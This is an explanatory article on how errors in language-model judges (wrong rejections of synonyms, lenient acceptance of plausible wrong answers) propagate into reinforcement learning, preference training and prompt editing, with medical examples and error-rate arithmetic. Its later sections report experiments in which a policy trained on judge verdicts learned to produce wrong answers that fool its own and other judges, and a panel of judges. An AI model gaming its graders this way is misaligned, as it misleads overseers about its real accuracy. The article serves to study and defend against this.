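# Noise and bias in language-model judges used to train or correct AI systems

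## How a model's verdict becomes a training or correction signal

A language-model judge is a language model that scores, compares or criticises what another system has written. Developers use these judges when simpler checks aren't enough. A program can test whether a sum is right or whether code runs, but it can't test whether a paragraph of medical advice is sound, and the doctors who can are slow and expensive. Some of the judge's verdicts go into evaluation reports for people to read. Others go straight back into the system that produced the answer and change its weights, its instructions or its next draft. Judges make mistakes in both cases, and the consequences of a mistake depend a good deal on how the verdict is used.

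Suppose a patient asks a medical chatbot whether to take antibiotics for acute rhinosinusitis, the blocked and painful sinuses that often follow a cold. The chatbot answers that most people get better within a couple of weeks without antibiotics, that a few recover sooner with them, and that the drugs have side effects. Suppose also that a careful review of the trials has concluded that the benefit is marginal and that doctors should weigh it against adverse effects. The answer agrees with the review, although the two share almost no wording. Now suppose that a judge, which must pass or fail the answer, wrongly fails it.

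### Four uses of the same verdict

In reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes a number. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a question. The judge scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical prompts. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored them. In this kind of training, when the judge fails the correct answer about antibiotics, the policy becomes slightly less likely to give that answer to the next patient.

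A judge can also pick the better of two answers, and the preferred and rejected answers become a training pair. Some developers train the policy directly on such pairs. Others first train a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict the preference and then scores the policy's answers in the judge's place. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a reward model trained this way. The company had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, with the order of the answers shuffled. It then averaged the four judgments and kept only the pairs with a clear gap between the scores, which left 66,000. If the antibiotics answer is wrongly rejected in one of these pairs, the reward model learns the judge's mistake and may repeat it when scoring answers the judge never read.

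The judge can also write its criticism in words, which another model uses to rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before each question. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* illustrates the appeal with a person judging cakes who likes the ganache and wants more cherries but records only "4/5", so the baker learns nothing about the cherries. Methods such as TextGrad pass on the whole comment. But a comment can be wrong in more detail than a number can. A judge that misread the antibiotics answer might write that it ignores adverse effects, and the edited prompt would then make the chatbot dwell on them with every later patient, though no weight in the model has changed.

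In self-revision, which Self-Refine, another method on the Stanford list, uses, the model that wrote the answer receives the criticism and tries again. The damage from a mistaken criticism is immediate and usually limited to one conversation. The model replaces a right answer with a worse one and sends that to the patient.

The practice of training models on AI verdicts is only a few years old. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bai and colleagues in 2022 and by Lee and colleagues in 2023 that replaced human preference labels with AI feedback. From 2023 on, researchers also catalogued what misleads such judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, reports that a judge may favour whichever answer comes first, prefer long answers, overrate fluent but weak reasoning, and favour text from models related to itself.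 Developers adopted the practice despite these problems. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all large Chinese models, but warns that developers often document these practices only in part.

### What the judge has to go on

A judge's task depends on whether it has a reference answer, meaning an answer that people know or agree to be right. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward systems, writes a reference-free judge as R(q, r), a function of the question and the response, and a reference-based judge as R(q, gt, r), where gt is the reference answer. If the judge of the antibiotics answer is given the review's conclusion, it has to recognize that "marginal benefit" and "a few recover sooner" mean much the same thing, whereas a judge without that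 conclusion needs enough medical information to assess the claim itself.

Developers may use judges with and without reference answers in the same training stage. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes both. A large model scores responses against a reference answer, partly to avoid the wrong rejections that rigid rules produce, and a separate reward model covers a broader range of requests because it needs no reference. A judge given a reference may also assess more than whether the response matches it. The prompt template in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) supplies the reference as extra context and asks for an evaluation of the entire response.

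A rubric breaks the judgment into a list of criteria, which the judge checks one by one. Gunjal and colleagues weight each criterion and compute

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

with 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. (They also tried handing the judge the whole list and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, which worked somewhat better.) For the antibiotics question the essential point might be that most patients recover without the drugs, the important one that side effects exist, and the optional one how long the illness lasts. The chatbot's answer meets all three and should score 1.0. If the judge fails to recognise the essential point in its plain wording, that single wrong tick brings the score down to 0.5.

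A pairwise judge chooses between two answers without scoring either. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLMs-as-Judges* that scores and choices aren't interchangeable, because a judge may give one answer 5 and another 4, then prefer the second when it compares them directly. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Different kinds of judge can be combined. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric for the prompt and another uses it to choose between two answers.

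Gunjal and colleagues compared several training signals on HealthBench, a test built from clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Policies trained on a plain 1-to-10 mark without a reference scored 23.9%. A reference answer raised that to 31.7%, and a rubric that a model had written using the reference raised it to 35.9%. When the model wrote the rubric without a reference, the score was 32.0%, so most of the rubric's advantage over the plain reference disappeared. HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics, which may favor policies trained on them, but the comparison suggests that a rubric mostly puts knowledge of the right answer into a form a judge can apply, rather than replacing that knowledge.

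### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

The usual reason for employing a judge is that the task has "no ground truth", and the phrase covers three rather different predicaments.

When trials are too few or too poor to settle whether a treatment works, a good answer has to convey that uncertainty. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on clinical evidence, requires an answer to get the certainty of the evidence right, as well as the direction and size of the effect. Judging whether an answer has done so is hard even for people. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), two experts labeled whether statements in AI-written conclusions agreed with a Cochrane review, the standard kind of systematic review in medicine. Even with the review to check against, the experts gave the same label only 69% of the time. The best model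 judge matched an expert about as often. That is a respectable result, but it also means that many of the judge's "errors" are labels that one expert would have agreed with.

In other cases the correct answer is known or could be worked out, but it isn't available while the loop is running. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, note that a perfect checker is often too expensive or technically infeasible to use in training, so a cheaper and less accurate one takes its place. One training run in *DeepSeek-R1* used 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps, more than five million answers in all. Rules marked those answers, since they were mostly mathematics and code. A panel of doctors won't read five million medical answers, but it could read 300, and researchers could use that trusted sample to estimate the judge's error rates.

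Some questions have several acceptable answers. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives creative writing as an example. *Echo-N1* (2025), on empathetic conversation, uses strong sample responses as references. These delayed the point at which the policy began to collect reward without improving, from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. But a judge that scores responses by their resemblance to a reference will wrongly reject many other good ways of consoling someone, even if the reference is excellent.

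### Wrong rejections, wrong acceptances and J

Where somebody can establish which answers are right, at least for a sample, it is possible to count the judge's mistakes. A wrong rejection (a false negative) fails a right answer. A wrong acceptance (a false positive) passes a wrong one. Here are invented counts for 200 answers to medical questions:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
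| Right answers | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 120 | 160 |

The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of right answers that the judge fails: 10 out of 40, or 0.25. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of wrong answers that it passes: 40 out of 160, also 0.25. Youden's index, which Rad and colleagues take from a 1950 paper by Youden, combines them:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

which comes to 0.5 here. It equals the gap between a right answer's chance of passing (0.75) and a wrong answer's chance (0.25). A perfect judge has a J of 1, a judge no better than chance has 0, and a judge with a negative J misleads.

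Accuracy alone can hide all this. The judge in the table gets 150 of 200 verdicts right, or 75%. A judge that failed every answer would get 80% right, but its J would be 0. A decent J also doesn't mean that most of the answers a judge passes are right. In the table, 40 of the 70 passes went to wrong answers, because there were many more wrong answers than right ones.

The counts also depend on what the designer means by "right". In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that passing a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a wrong acceptance if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but not if the designer wanted only the answer.

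The table doesn't show the pattern of the mistakes. Egashira and colleagues call an error random, or noise, when its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. The probability of a systematic error, or bias, also depends on some other feature of the question or answer. The ten wrong rejections above might be spread randomly among the right answers, or they might all be answers that said "side effects" where the reference said "adverse effects". FNR is 0.25 either way. But random error rates stay the same during training, whereas systematic error rates can change because the policy may learn to produce or avoid the feature. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic wrong acceptance exploitable when the policy can produce the triggering feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

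A judge can be consistently wrong. If it fails every answer that contains a certain phrase, asking it again and averaging the verdicts won't help. DeepSeek compared each pair of answers four times and shuffled their order each time, so the errors from the judge's preference for whichever answer came first partly cancelled out. Repeating the comparisons in the same order would have left that preference in place.

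### How GRPO turns marks into updates

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is the reinforcement-learning method behind *DeepSeek-R1* and much of the research on unreliable judges. DeepSeek still used it for the specialist models that went into its successor, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The method has no fixed idea of a good score. It takes a group of answers to the same question and asks how far each one's reward lies above or below the group's average:

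advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the antibiotics question and three are right. A perfect judge gives those three a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The average reward is 0.375, and the advantages are +1.29 for each right answer and −0.77 for each wrong one. If the judge wrongly fails one of the three right answers, all eight advantages change. The failed answer's advantage drops from +1.29 to −0.58, so training makes a right answer less likely. The other two right answers rise to +1.73, and the five wrong ones are penalized less than before, at −0.58.

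Dividing by the standard deviation also makes advantages larger when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If the judge passes only one of 16 answers to a hard question, that answer's advantage is about 3.9, the largest that a group of 16 pass-or-fail marks can produce. If all 16 answers were in fact wrong, a perfect judge would have failed them all, and the group would not have changed the policy. The one mistaken pass instead pushes the policy strongly towards a wrong answer.

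In the table above, right answers earn 0.75 on average and wrong ones 0.25. Subtracting the group's average leaves only the gap between them, which is J. Gupta and Joshi explain that J therefore scales the learning signal. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales it again. This holds only when the judge's errors depend solely on whether the answer is right.

### The same mistake in a report and in a loop

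If a judge wrongly rejects 10 of 40 correct answers in an evaluation, the reported score is too low. Someone who later learns the judge's error rates can correct the score, and the errors have not changed the chatbot.

A judge's errors are difficult, if not impossible, to correct once they have entered a training or correction loop. Training optimises what the judge rewards, whatever its designer intended, so the judge's errors become part of the policy's behaviour, according to Gupta and Joshi. The judge then marks answers from the altered policy, and its error rates on earlier answers may no longer apply, particularly if the errors were systematic. Editing a prompt in response to a wrong verdict has a similar effect, because the bad instruction shapes every answer the judge sees next.

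Some current designs also make the mistakes harder to notice. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy itself judges tasks that are hard to verify, and training improves both roles together. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust, and they may be, but if the policy is wrong about antibiotics, the judge probably is too. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates rubrics, used a separate judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, to train a policy on 1,204 HealthBench prompts. It then tested the policy on 500 other prompts against expert-written rubrics, which guards against a badly written training rubric. But the same model judged the test, so a policy that had learned what that particular judge scores highly could have received undeserved credit in both training and testing.

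## When the judge rejects a right answer in different words

The antibiotics example in the last section was hypothetical, but Jung and colleagues found a real judge making almost the same mistake. They split AI-written conclusions into single facts and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini decide whether a Cochrane review supported each one. One of these facts was that antibiotics do little to shorten symptoms in children with acute upper respiratory infections or acute rhinosinusitis. The review covered the common cold and acute purulent rhinitis, a runny nose with thick, coloured mucus. It found that people with colds who took antibiotics did no better than those who took a placebo.

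Both doctors who checked this fact marked it as supported. The judge marked it as not supported, although it quoted the same sentence from the review as the doctors did and agreed that the review found no benefit. It objected that the fact mentioned rhinosinusitis where the review had purulent rhinitis, and "longer-term symptom duration" where the review had persistence of symptoms.

### How a different word becomes a different claim

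A judge with a reference answer must decide which differences between the reference and the answer being judged matter, since two texts that mean the same thing usually differ in many small ways. Comparing the words isn't enough, because "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing with no word in common, while changing one word in "better than placebo" to make it "better than surgery" produces a different claim.

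The judge's instructions can lead it to reject a right answer in different words. In a companion task, the judge checked whether an AI's conclusion covered each fact from the review, and Jung and colleagues told it to focus on meaning rather than exact wording. In the same prompt, they told it to be rigorous, to accept a fact only if that required no further inference, and to reject it if the time frame or comparison group didn't match. Those rules are sensible for medical evidence, but a judge that fails to connect two medical terms will see a mismatch and reject the fact under them. The doctors' guidelines had a similar rule, which was to withhold support from any fact that needed outside knowledge. In the antibiotics case, the judge arguably followed that rule more literally than the doctors, who used what they knew about sinuses.

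A judge can reject a correct answer even when it differs from the reference answer only by an acceptable synonym. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images, using language-model judges to compare their short answers with reference answers. One of the judges, OpenAI's GPT-5, rejected "no disease" and "no damage" where the reference answer was "none". Whether such answers are equivalent depends on the question. "None" and "no disease" mean the same thing if the question is what disease the scan shows, but not if it is which organ is enlarged, so a judge can't tell whether they match without considering the question.

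Clinical equivalence is harder to judge. Purulent rhinitis and rhinosinusitis are not synonyms, but the doctors treated them as equivalent when asking whether antibiotics help. They would have to distinguish them if the question were whether an infection had reached the sinuses. A correct judgment therefore depends on both what the terms mean and which of their differences matter to the question.

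An answer can also be right but differ in meaning from the reference. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice questions into open ones by removing the options, which left some questions with more than one reasonable answer. Three of these had asked the candidate to pick out an incorrect statement. Without the list, the models made up their own false statements, which were valid answers to the open question but didn't match the answer key.

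A senior physician reviewed 71 usable cases in which one doctor had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven AI judges. In 20 of them, the answer took a valid view of the question that differed from the answer key's. The doctors had accepted 19 of those 20 answers, which means that all seven judges had rejected those 19. However, 13 of the 20 cases came from a single doctor whose marking of shared control questions was out of line with everyone else's. Without that doctor's cases, the doctors had accepted all seven remaining answers, which points the same way but is much weaker evidence.

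Some apparent wrong rejections are hard cases. In an example from Jung and colleagues, a review stated that extra physical rehabilitation on top of the usual kind may help people after a stroke. The AI concluded that higher doses of therapy generally bring better movement in the later stages of recovery. One doctor thought this covered the review's fact, but the other doctor and the judge thought it didn't.

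Across the whole coverage task, the two doctors gave the same label 83% of the time, and the judge agreed with a doctor 85% of the time on average. A third doctor settled the disagreements, which let the researchers count the judge's errors. The published FNR of 0.20 and FPR of 0.03 work out at nine wrong rejections among the 45 facts that the conclusions covered and two wrong acceptances among the 68 that they didn't. The judge was quite accurate overall, and most of its mistakes were wrong rejections.

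Letting the judge reason for longer made this worse. With the same prompt and sampling settings, wrong rejections rose from nine to between 19 and 23, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed, while wrong acceptances fell by one at most. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also rejected many more of the covered facts at its medium and high reasoning settings than at its lower ones. The study doesn't establish why. One plausible explanation is that a judge that looks for longer finds more differences, and under a strict prompt each one is a reason to reject.

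### A cautious choice for evaluation, and its cost in training

Byun and colleagues chose a judge they knew rejected too many right answers. They asked three models whether the predicted answer and the reference were semantically equivalent, and had a human expert label 125 of the answers. The small model they chose, Qwen3-4B, had a precision of 0.906 (58 of the 64 answers it passed were right) and a recall of 0.753 (it passed 58 of the 77 right answers), so its false-negative rate (FNR) was 0.25.

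| Judge | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 19 of 77 | 6 of 48 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 of 77 | 12 of 48 |
| GPT-5 | 34 of 77 | 2 of 48 |

The right-hand column makes wrong acceptances look more common than they were. Of the 500 answers, the expert read all those that at least one judge had accepted, but only 35 of the 410 that all three had rejected. Qwen3-4B's six wrong acceptances are therefore its total for all 500 answers, of which probably more than 400 were wrong, and that puts its FPR below 2%. Its FNR doesn't shrink in the same way, because any right answers among the unread rejections would push it above 0.25.

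The researchers preferred wrong rejections because a wrong acceptance credits the model with something it didn't get right and inflates its measured accuracy. A wrong rejection, as they put it, merely makes the evaluation more conservative. For a report that people will use to decide whether a medical model is safe, this is a reasonable choice. It isn't free even there. Their main finding is that the models are more confident than they are accurate, and a judge that fails right answers makes that gap look wider. (The gap also appears on yes/no questions, which they scored without a judge, so the finding survives.)

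In training, the "conservative" error of rejecting a right answer does more damage. Suppose only one of a policy's eight answers to a hard question is right. If the judge rejects that answer because it uses a synonym, all eight get the same reward, and under GRPO the policy learns nothing from the right one.

The harm is different if the judge rejects only some right answers, such as those that say "side effects" where the reference says "adverse effects". The policy can then raise its reward by learning the reference's vocabulary without giving better medical advice, and patients may find its answers harder to read. The judge would also wrongly reject fewer answers as this happened, so it would seem to be improving.

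For training, the larger Qwen model looks like the best choice of the three. It accepted 16 more of the 77 right answers than Qwen3-4B did, about a fifth, and six more of the over 400 wrong ones. This assumes that the extra wrong acceptances have no pattern that a policy could learn to produce, which nobody tested here. GPT-5, by far the most capable of the three in general, rejected the most right answers, so a more capable judge isn't necessarily better at recognizing a right answer in different words.

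### Judges that forgive too much

There is good evidence that language-model judges are not pedantic about wording. In the Polish exam study, the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was more lenient than the doctors. It passed 270 of 743 answers, while the doctors passed 220. Agreement between the judge and the doctors, corrected for chance, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. This is respectable but well below the 0.92 that the doctors reached among themselves on control questions, after the researchers excluded one doctor who marked differently from the rest.

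Among the 71 disagreements, 14 answers contained medical terms that don't exist, including hybrids of Polish with English or Latin, and the doctors failed 12 of them. Ten contained real terms with the wrong spelling or notation, and the doctors failed nine. Another 14, which partly overlap with these, included what the key required but added something unnecessary and wrong, and the doctors failed all of them. All seven AI judges had passed every one of these failed answers. The figures show that judges can miss errors that doctors catch, but not how often this happens in general, because Lasik and colleagues selected cases where doctor and judges disagreed.

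The doctors had reason to care about made-up terms in medical answers. Such a term suggests that the writer doesn't know the terminology well, and someone who acts on the answer may not be able to look the term up, which isn't a problem for a judge that can guess the intended meaning.

Lasik and colleagues attribute both the judges' acceptance of a nonsense word and their rejection of good alternative answers to the answer key. The judges tended to pass or fail an answer according to whether it contained what the key contained, even if a passing answer had other faults or a failing one was sound. This explanation fits the evidence better than pedantry does, because a garbled version of the expected term still points to the expected content, while a valid answer from another angle doesn't. It also fits the antibiotics case if the judge treated the review's named conditions and outcomes as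 the required content.

*HIVMedQA* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2025), a study of HIV care, offers more evidence in the judges' favour. GPT-4o reworded expert-approved answers without changing their meaning, then judged the rewordings against the original answers. It gave them between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 5 on each of five qualities, such as comprehension and recall of knowledge. The rewordings scored only 0.47 out of 1 on a measure of how far their medical terms overlapped with those in the originals. Adding lists of synonyms and reducing words to their dictionary forms raised that to 0.53 at best.

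The overlap measure also did badly on real answers. The reference answer to one question named *Cryptosporidium parvum*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, as the most likely cause. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named *Cryptosporidium*, explained which symptoms and test results supported that diagnosis, and scored 0.15. Much of the penalty was for the length of the explanation, though part of it was arguably fair because the answer named only the genus, not the species.

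The near-perfect marks for the rewordings are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the rewordings, and the researchers had picked the judge's prompt from several candidates because it gave the rewordings the highest scores. The published examples also keep the decisive term. In one, the sentence about *Cryptosporidium parvum* only changes its word order and replaces "causal" with "responsible". This shows that the judge can cope with a rearranged sentence, but not that it would accept a different name for the disease.

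### Testing a judge with substituted synonyms

A more direct test is to take an answer that the judge has passed, replace a word with a synonym, and see whether the verdict changes. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, did this with school science questions. They gave their judge, Qwen 2.5-72B, the question, a reference answer and a student's answer. They automatically altered the students' answers with typing errors, stray words, paraphrases and synonyms. Synonym substitution lowered the judge's accuracy the most, while paraphrasing made almost no difference.

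These two results are strange if the judge has trouble with rewording itself, because a paraphrase usually changes more words than a synonym does. The two cases that Deng and colleagues print suggest an explanation. In one, the question asked what would happen when someone closed a switch in a circuit, and the reference answer was that the motor would run. A student wrote, "The motor will go on," and the judge passed it. The software changed this to "The alarm will go off," and the judge failed it. The judge was right, because the reference doesn't mention an alarm and the new sentence is a different answer. Counting the changed verdict as a wrong rejection would attribute the software's mistake to the judge.

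In the other case, a student had explained that topaz was the hardest of several minerals because none of the tools could scratch it. The substitutions garbled the sentence so badly that its meaning is unclear. Rejecting it may be defensible, but the judge's reason is not, because the judge said the student had chosen quartz, and the word "quartz" appeared nowhere in the answer.

So the measured drop has at least two causes: the judge rejected some synonyms, and some of the substitutions weren't synonyms. A useful version of the test has to separate them. It starts with answers that both a knowledgeable person and the judge have marked right. Someone who knows the field then changes one term in each answer, for example "side effects" to "adverse effects", and a second person, who hasn't seen the judge's verdict, checks whether the answer is still right. The judge then marks both versions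 of each answer that passes this check.

The unchanged version matters because a judge may grade identical text differently the second time. Suppose it fails three of 100 answers when it grades them again unaltered, and 15 of the same 100 after the substitutions. The new words then account for about 12 percentage points of the failure rate. Grouping the results by type of change helps, since a judge might accept every drug's brand name and still make errors on related conditions.

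The test also needs substitutions that change the meaning, like "motor" to "alarm", which the judge should reject. Without them, a judge that accepts every answer would get a perfect score. The best ones are close to the right answer, such as a related drug that works differently, or a condition that doctors treat as equivalent for some questions but not for the one being asked.

Asking the judge the same question many times is no substitute for this test, because a judge can be consistently wrong. Deng and colleagues ran their judge ten times on each answer and kept only the verdicts on which enough of the runs agreed. The strictest threshold kept 86% of the pass-or-fail verdicts, and 81% of those matched the human labels, compared with 77% at the loosest threshold.

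### What helps, and what it may let through

To handle answers from another angle, a designer can give the judge several references, one for each acceptable reading of the question. The judge should require a match with one whole reference, because an answer that takes half its content from each of two references may satisfy neither, or contradict itself. An answer may also match a reference for a reading the user plainly didn't intend. Some questions, such as the Polish ones that asked for any false statement, have too many right answers to list. The judge would have to decide whether the statement was false without the protection of a reference. When Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues took the reference away from their judge, every model's score went up, by an average of 0.73 points out of 5, which they took as a sign that the judge had become too generous. For questions with too many right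 answers to list, it may be better to put the missing context back into the question.

Lists of equivalent terms handle plain synonyms and are easy to inspect, but they helped the HIV study's overlap measure only a little. That measure counted two terms as a match if their synonym lists shared any entry, so a word with two senses could match unrelated ideas. For example, "discharge" might link fluid from a wound with a patient's release from hospital. Clinical equivalents are less suited to a list because they hold for some questions and not for others. An entry equating purulent rhinitis with rhinosinusitis would have correctly matched the fact about antibiotics, but it would also pass a wrong answer about whether an infection had reached the sinuses. Each such entry needs a note of the questions it applies to.

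A designer can also ask the judge whether two answers have the same medical meaning in the context of the question, even if the wording differs. Byun and colleagues used almost exactly this wording to group a model's answers by meaning, and a shorter version for their judges. Asking clearly is worthwhile but fixes little by itself. In the table above, the same prompt produced three wrong rejections from one model and 34 from another. The prompt also doesn't specify how much detail counts as meaning. A lenient judge may accept *Cryptosporidium* for *Cryptosporidium parvum* when the species matters, or accept an invented term because its intended meaning is clear. If terminology matters, as it did to the Polish doctors, the judge should mark it separately, so that a bad term lowers that mark without making a right diagnosis count as wrong. Some designers have a second model recheck the rejected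 answers, which has its own drawbacks.

Worked examples can show the judge what to accept, but the results are mixed. When Jung and colleagues added six of them to the prompt for checking facts against a review, the judge's accuracy rose from 76% to 83%. In the companion task, checking whether a conclusion covered the review's facts, the examples mostly made the judge more permissive. It correctly accepted two more of the 45 facts that the conclusions covered, but wrongly accepted eight more of the 68 that they didn't.

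## When the judge accepts a wrong answer that looks right

In the HIV study, every model's score went up when the judge was no longer given the reference answer. The judge could still have worked out the right answer, but the task didn't require it to. A judge that has only a question and a finished answer can accept the answer because it is on topic, uses the right terms and gives a number of about the right size. This usually works because such answers are usually right, but it fails when an answer has all of these qualities and is wrong.

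### Judging by plausibility

Most answers look good when judged on their own. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated responses to 5,000 prompts without references, and the scores bunched near the top of the scale.

Some wrong answers contain no sign of their error. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. The reply looks careful, and a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge could also read the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Using a more expensive judge didn't solve the problem. On a benchmark of claims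 checked against source texts, three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold reached a Youden's J of only 0.13 to 0.17 without the source, and 0.55 to 0.59 with it.

A judge may already know the answer to a question about arithmetic or medicine, and can then compare other answers with it. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had experts mark 1,200 long answers to questions in finance, maths and reasoning. They then gave model judges pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and asked which was right. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.78 on questions it had itself answered correctly and 0.30 on questions it had got wrong. Giving it a correct reference answer written by a person raised the second figure to 0.83. GPT-4o could evidently compare two answers well enough, but on the questions it had got wrong it lacked a right answer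 to compare them with.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

In an experiment published in July 2026, researchers trained Qwen3 models on the models' own verdicts about answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The same model then judged every answer without seeing a reference answer, giving it a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as a pass. The researchers told the judge that it was a strict grader and should solve each problem independently. They then paired passing and failing answers to the same question and trained the model to prefer the passing ones.

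To find out what the policy was learning, the researchers used an anchor check, a test of correctness hidden from both the judge and the policy. A program checked the policy's final answers to 1,319 other questions against the answer key. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, so wording was not an issue.

Over three runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. Anyone who saw only the judge's verdicts would have thought the model was already good and improving.

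The researchers also ran a control in which they rewarded exact matches with the answer key instead of the judge's approval. The inflation didn't appear, so it came from the judge's verdicts rather than from the training method alone. Even with this perfect reward, accuracy rose by only three percentage points in such a short run, so the flat accuracy under the judge can't show how much a bad judge would reduce learning in a long one.

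The self-training made the policy better at writing wrong answers that look right to language models in general, not just to its own judge. Among judges that had played no part in the training, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the policy's wrong answers before the self-training and 57% afterwards, and Google's Gemma-3-12B went from 76% to 92%. A third, a larger Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, accepted 77% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

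### How far the pass rate can drift from accuracy

A judge's pass rate has two parts, the right answers it passes and the wrong answers it passes:

pass rate = accuracy × (1 − FNR) + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

Subtracting accuracy from both sides leaves the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR

The judge's pass rate minus the policy's true accuracy grows when the judge accepts wrong answers and shrinks when it rejects correct ones. This gap is largest when the judge accepts every wrong answer (FPR = 1) and rejects no correct ones (FNR = 0), so it can't exceed 1 − accuracy, the share of the policy's answers that are wrong.

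With an accuracy of 0.20, the ceiling is 0.80. Before training the gap was 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52, which means that the judge was already accepting at least 65% of wrong answers. After training, its J was 0.06. Combined with the pass rate of 0.94, that gives an FPR of about 0.93 and an FNR of about 0.01, and the formula becomes

0.80 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.01 ≈ 0.74

which is the observed gap, close to the worst possible. At that point the judge was passing nearly everything, and its verdicts carried almost no information about which answers were right.

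A small gap between the number of answers a judge passes and the number that are right doesn't show that the judge is good. Suppose 40 of 200 answers are right, and a judge passes 20 of those and 20 of the wrong ones. The gap is zero because the judge passed 40 answers, but half of those passes are mistakes. A developer also needs to know how often the judge passes wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones.

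### Why a panel of three judges still accepted 55%

A panel of judges from different companies can still accept most wrong answers, even when every judge must approve. The researchers tested such a panel, made up of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, on the trained policy's answers. It accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run, and the average over three runs was 65%.

Most of this failure comes from how bad the individual judges had become. In the run where the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, multiplying the judges' FPRs shows that all three would still have accepted 47% if their errors had been independent. The rest comes from shared mistakes. The strictest judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two barely helped. All three were responding to how plausible an answer looked, and models tend to find the same answers plausible. Judges share errors outside maths too. On the medical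 test HealthBench, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that three language-model judges repeated another model's errors in 56% of their verdicts, about twice as often as expected if their errors were independent.

Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%, because the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once. Accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that wasn't part of the reward also rose, from 56% to 85%.

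A judge from another model family may still help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. However, the solvers in that study had not been trained to get the checker's approval. When the self-play researchers trained a Qwen policy against a Llama judge, the gap was still 0.40.

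### Answering before judging

The remedy that worked was to require the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Under this rule, Qwen3-4B accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. When it was told to solve the problem first and reject when uncertain, but not required to write down an answer and match it, it accepted 71.9%.

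Those percentages come from a sample of 128 questions, so the 1.2% is probably a single answer. A larger test supports the low error rate. The researchers had the judge solve all 1,319 problems without seeing the policy's answers, then compared its answers with the policy's. The judge wrongly accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and correctly accepted 97% of the right ones, for a J of 0.96. A Llama judge that had been nearly useless, with a J of 0.08, reached 0.91 when it had to commit to its own answer first.

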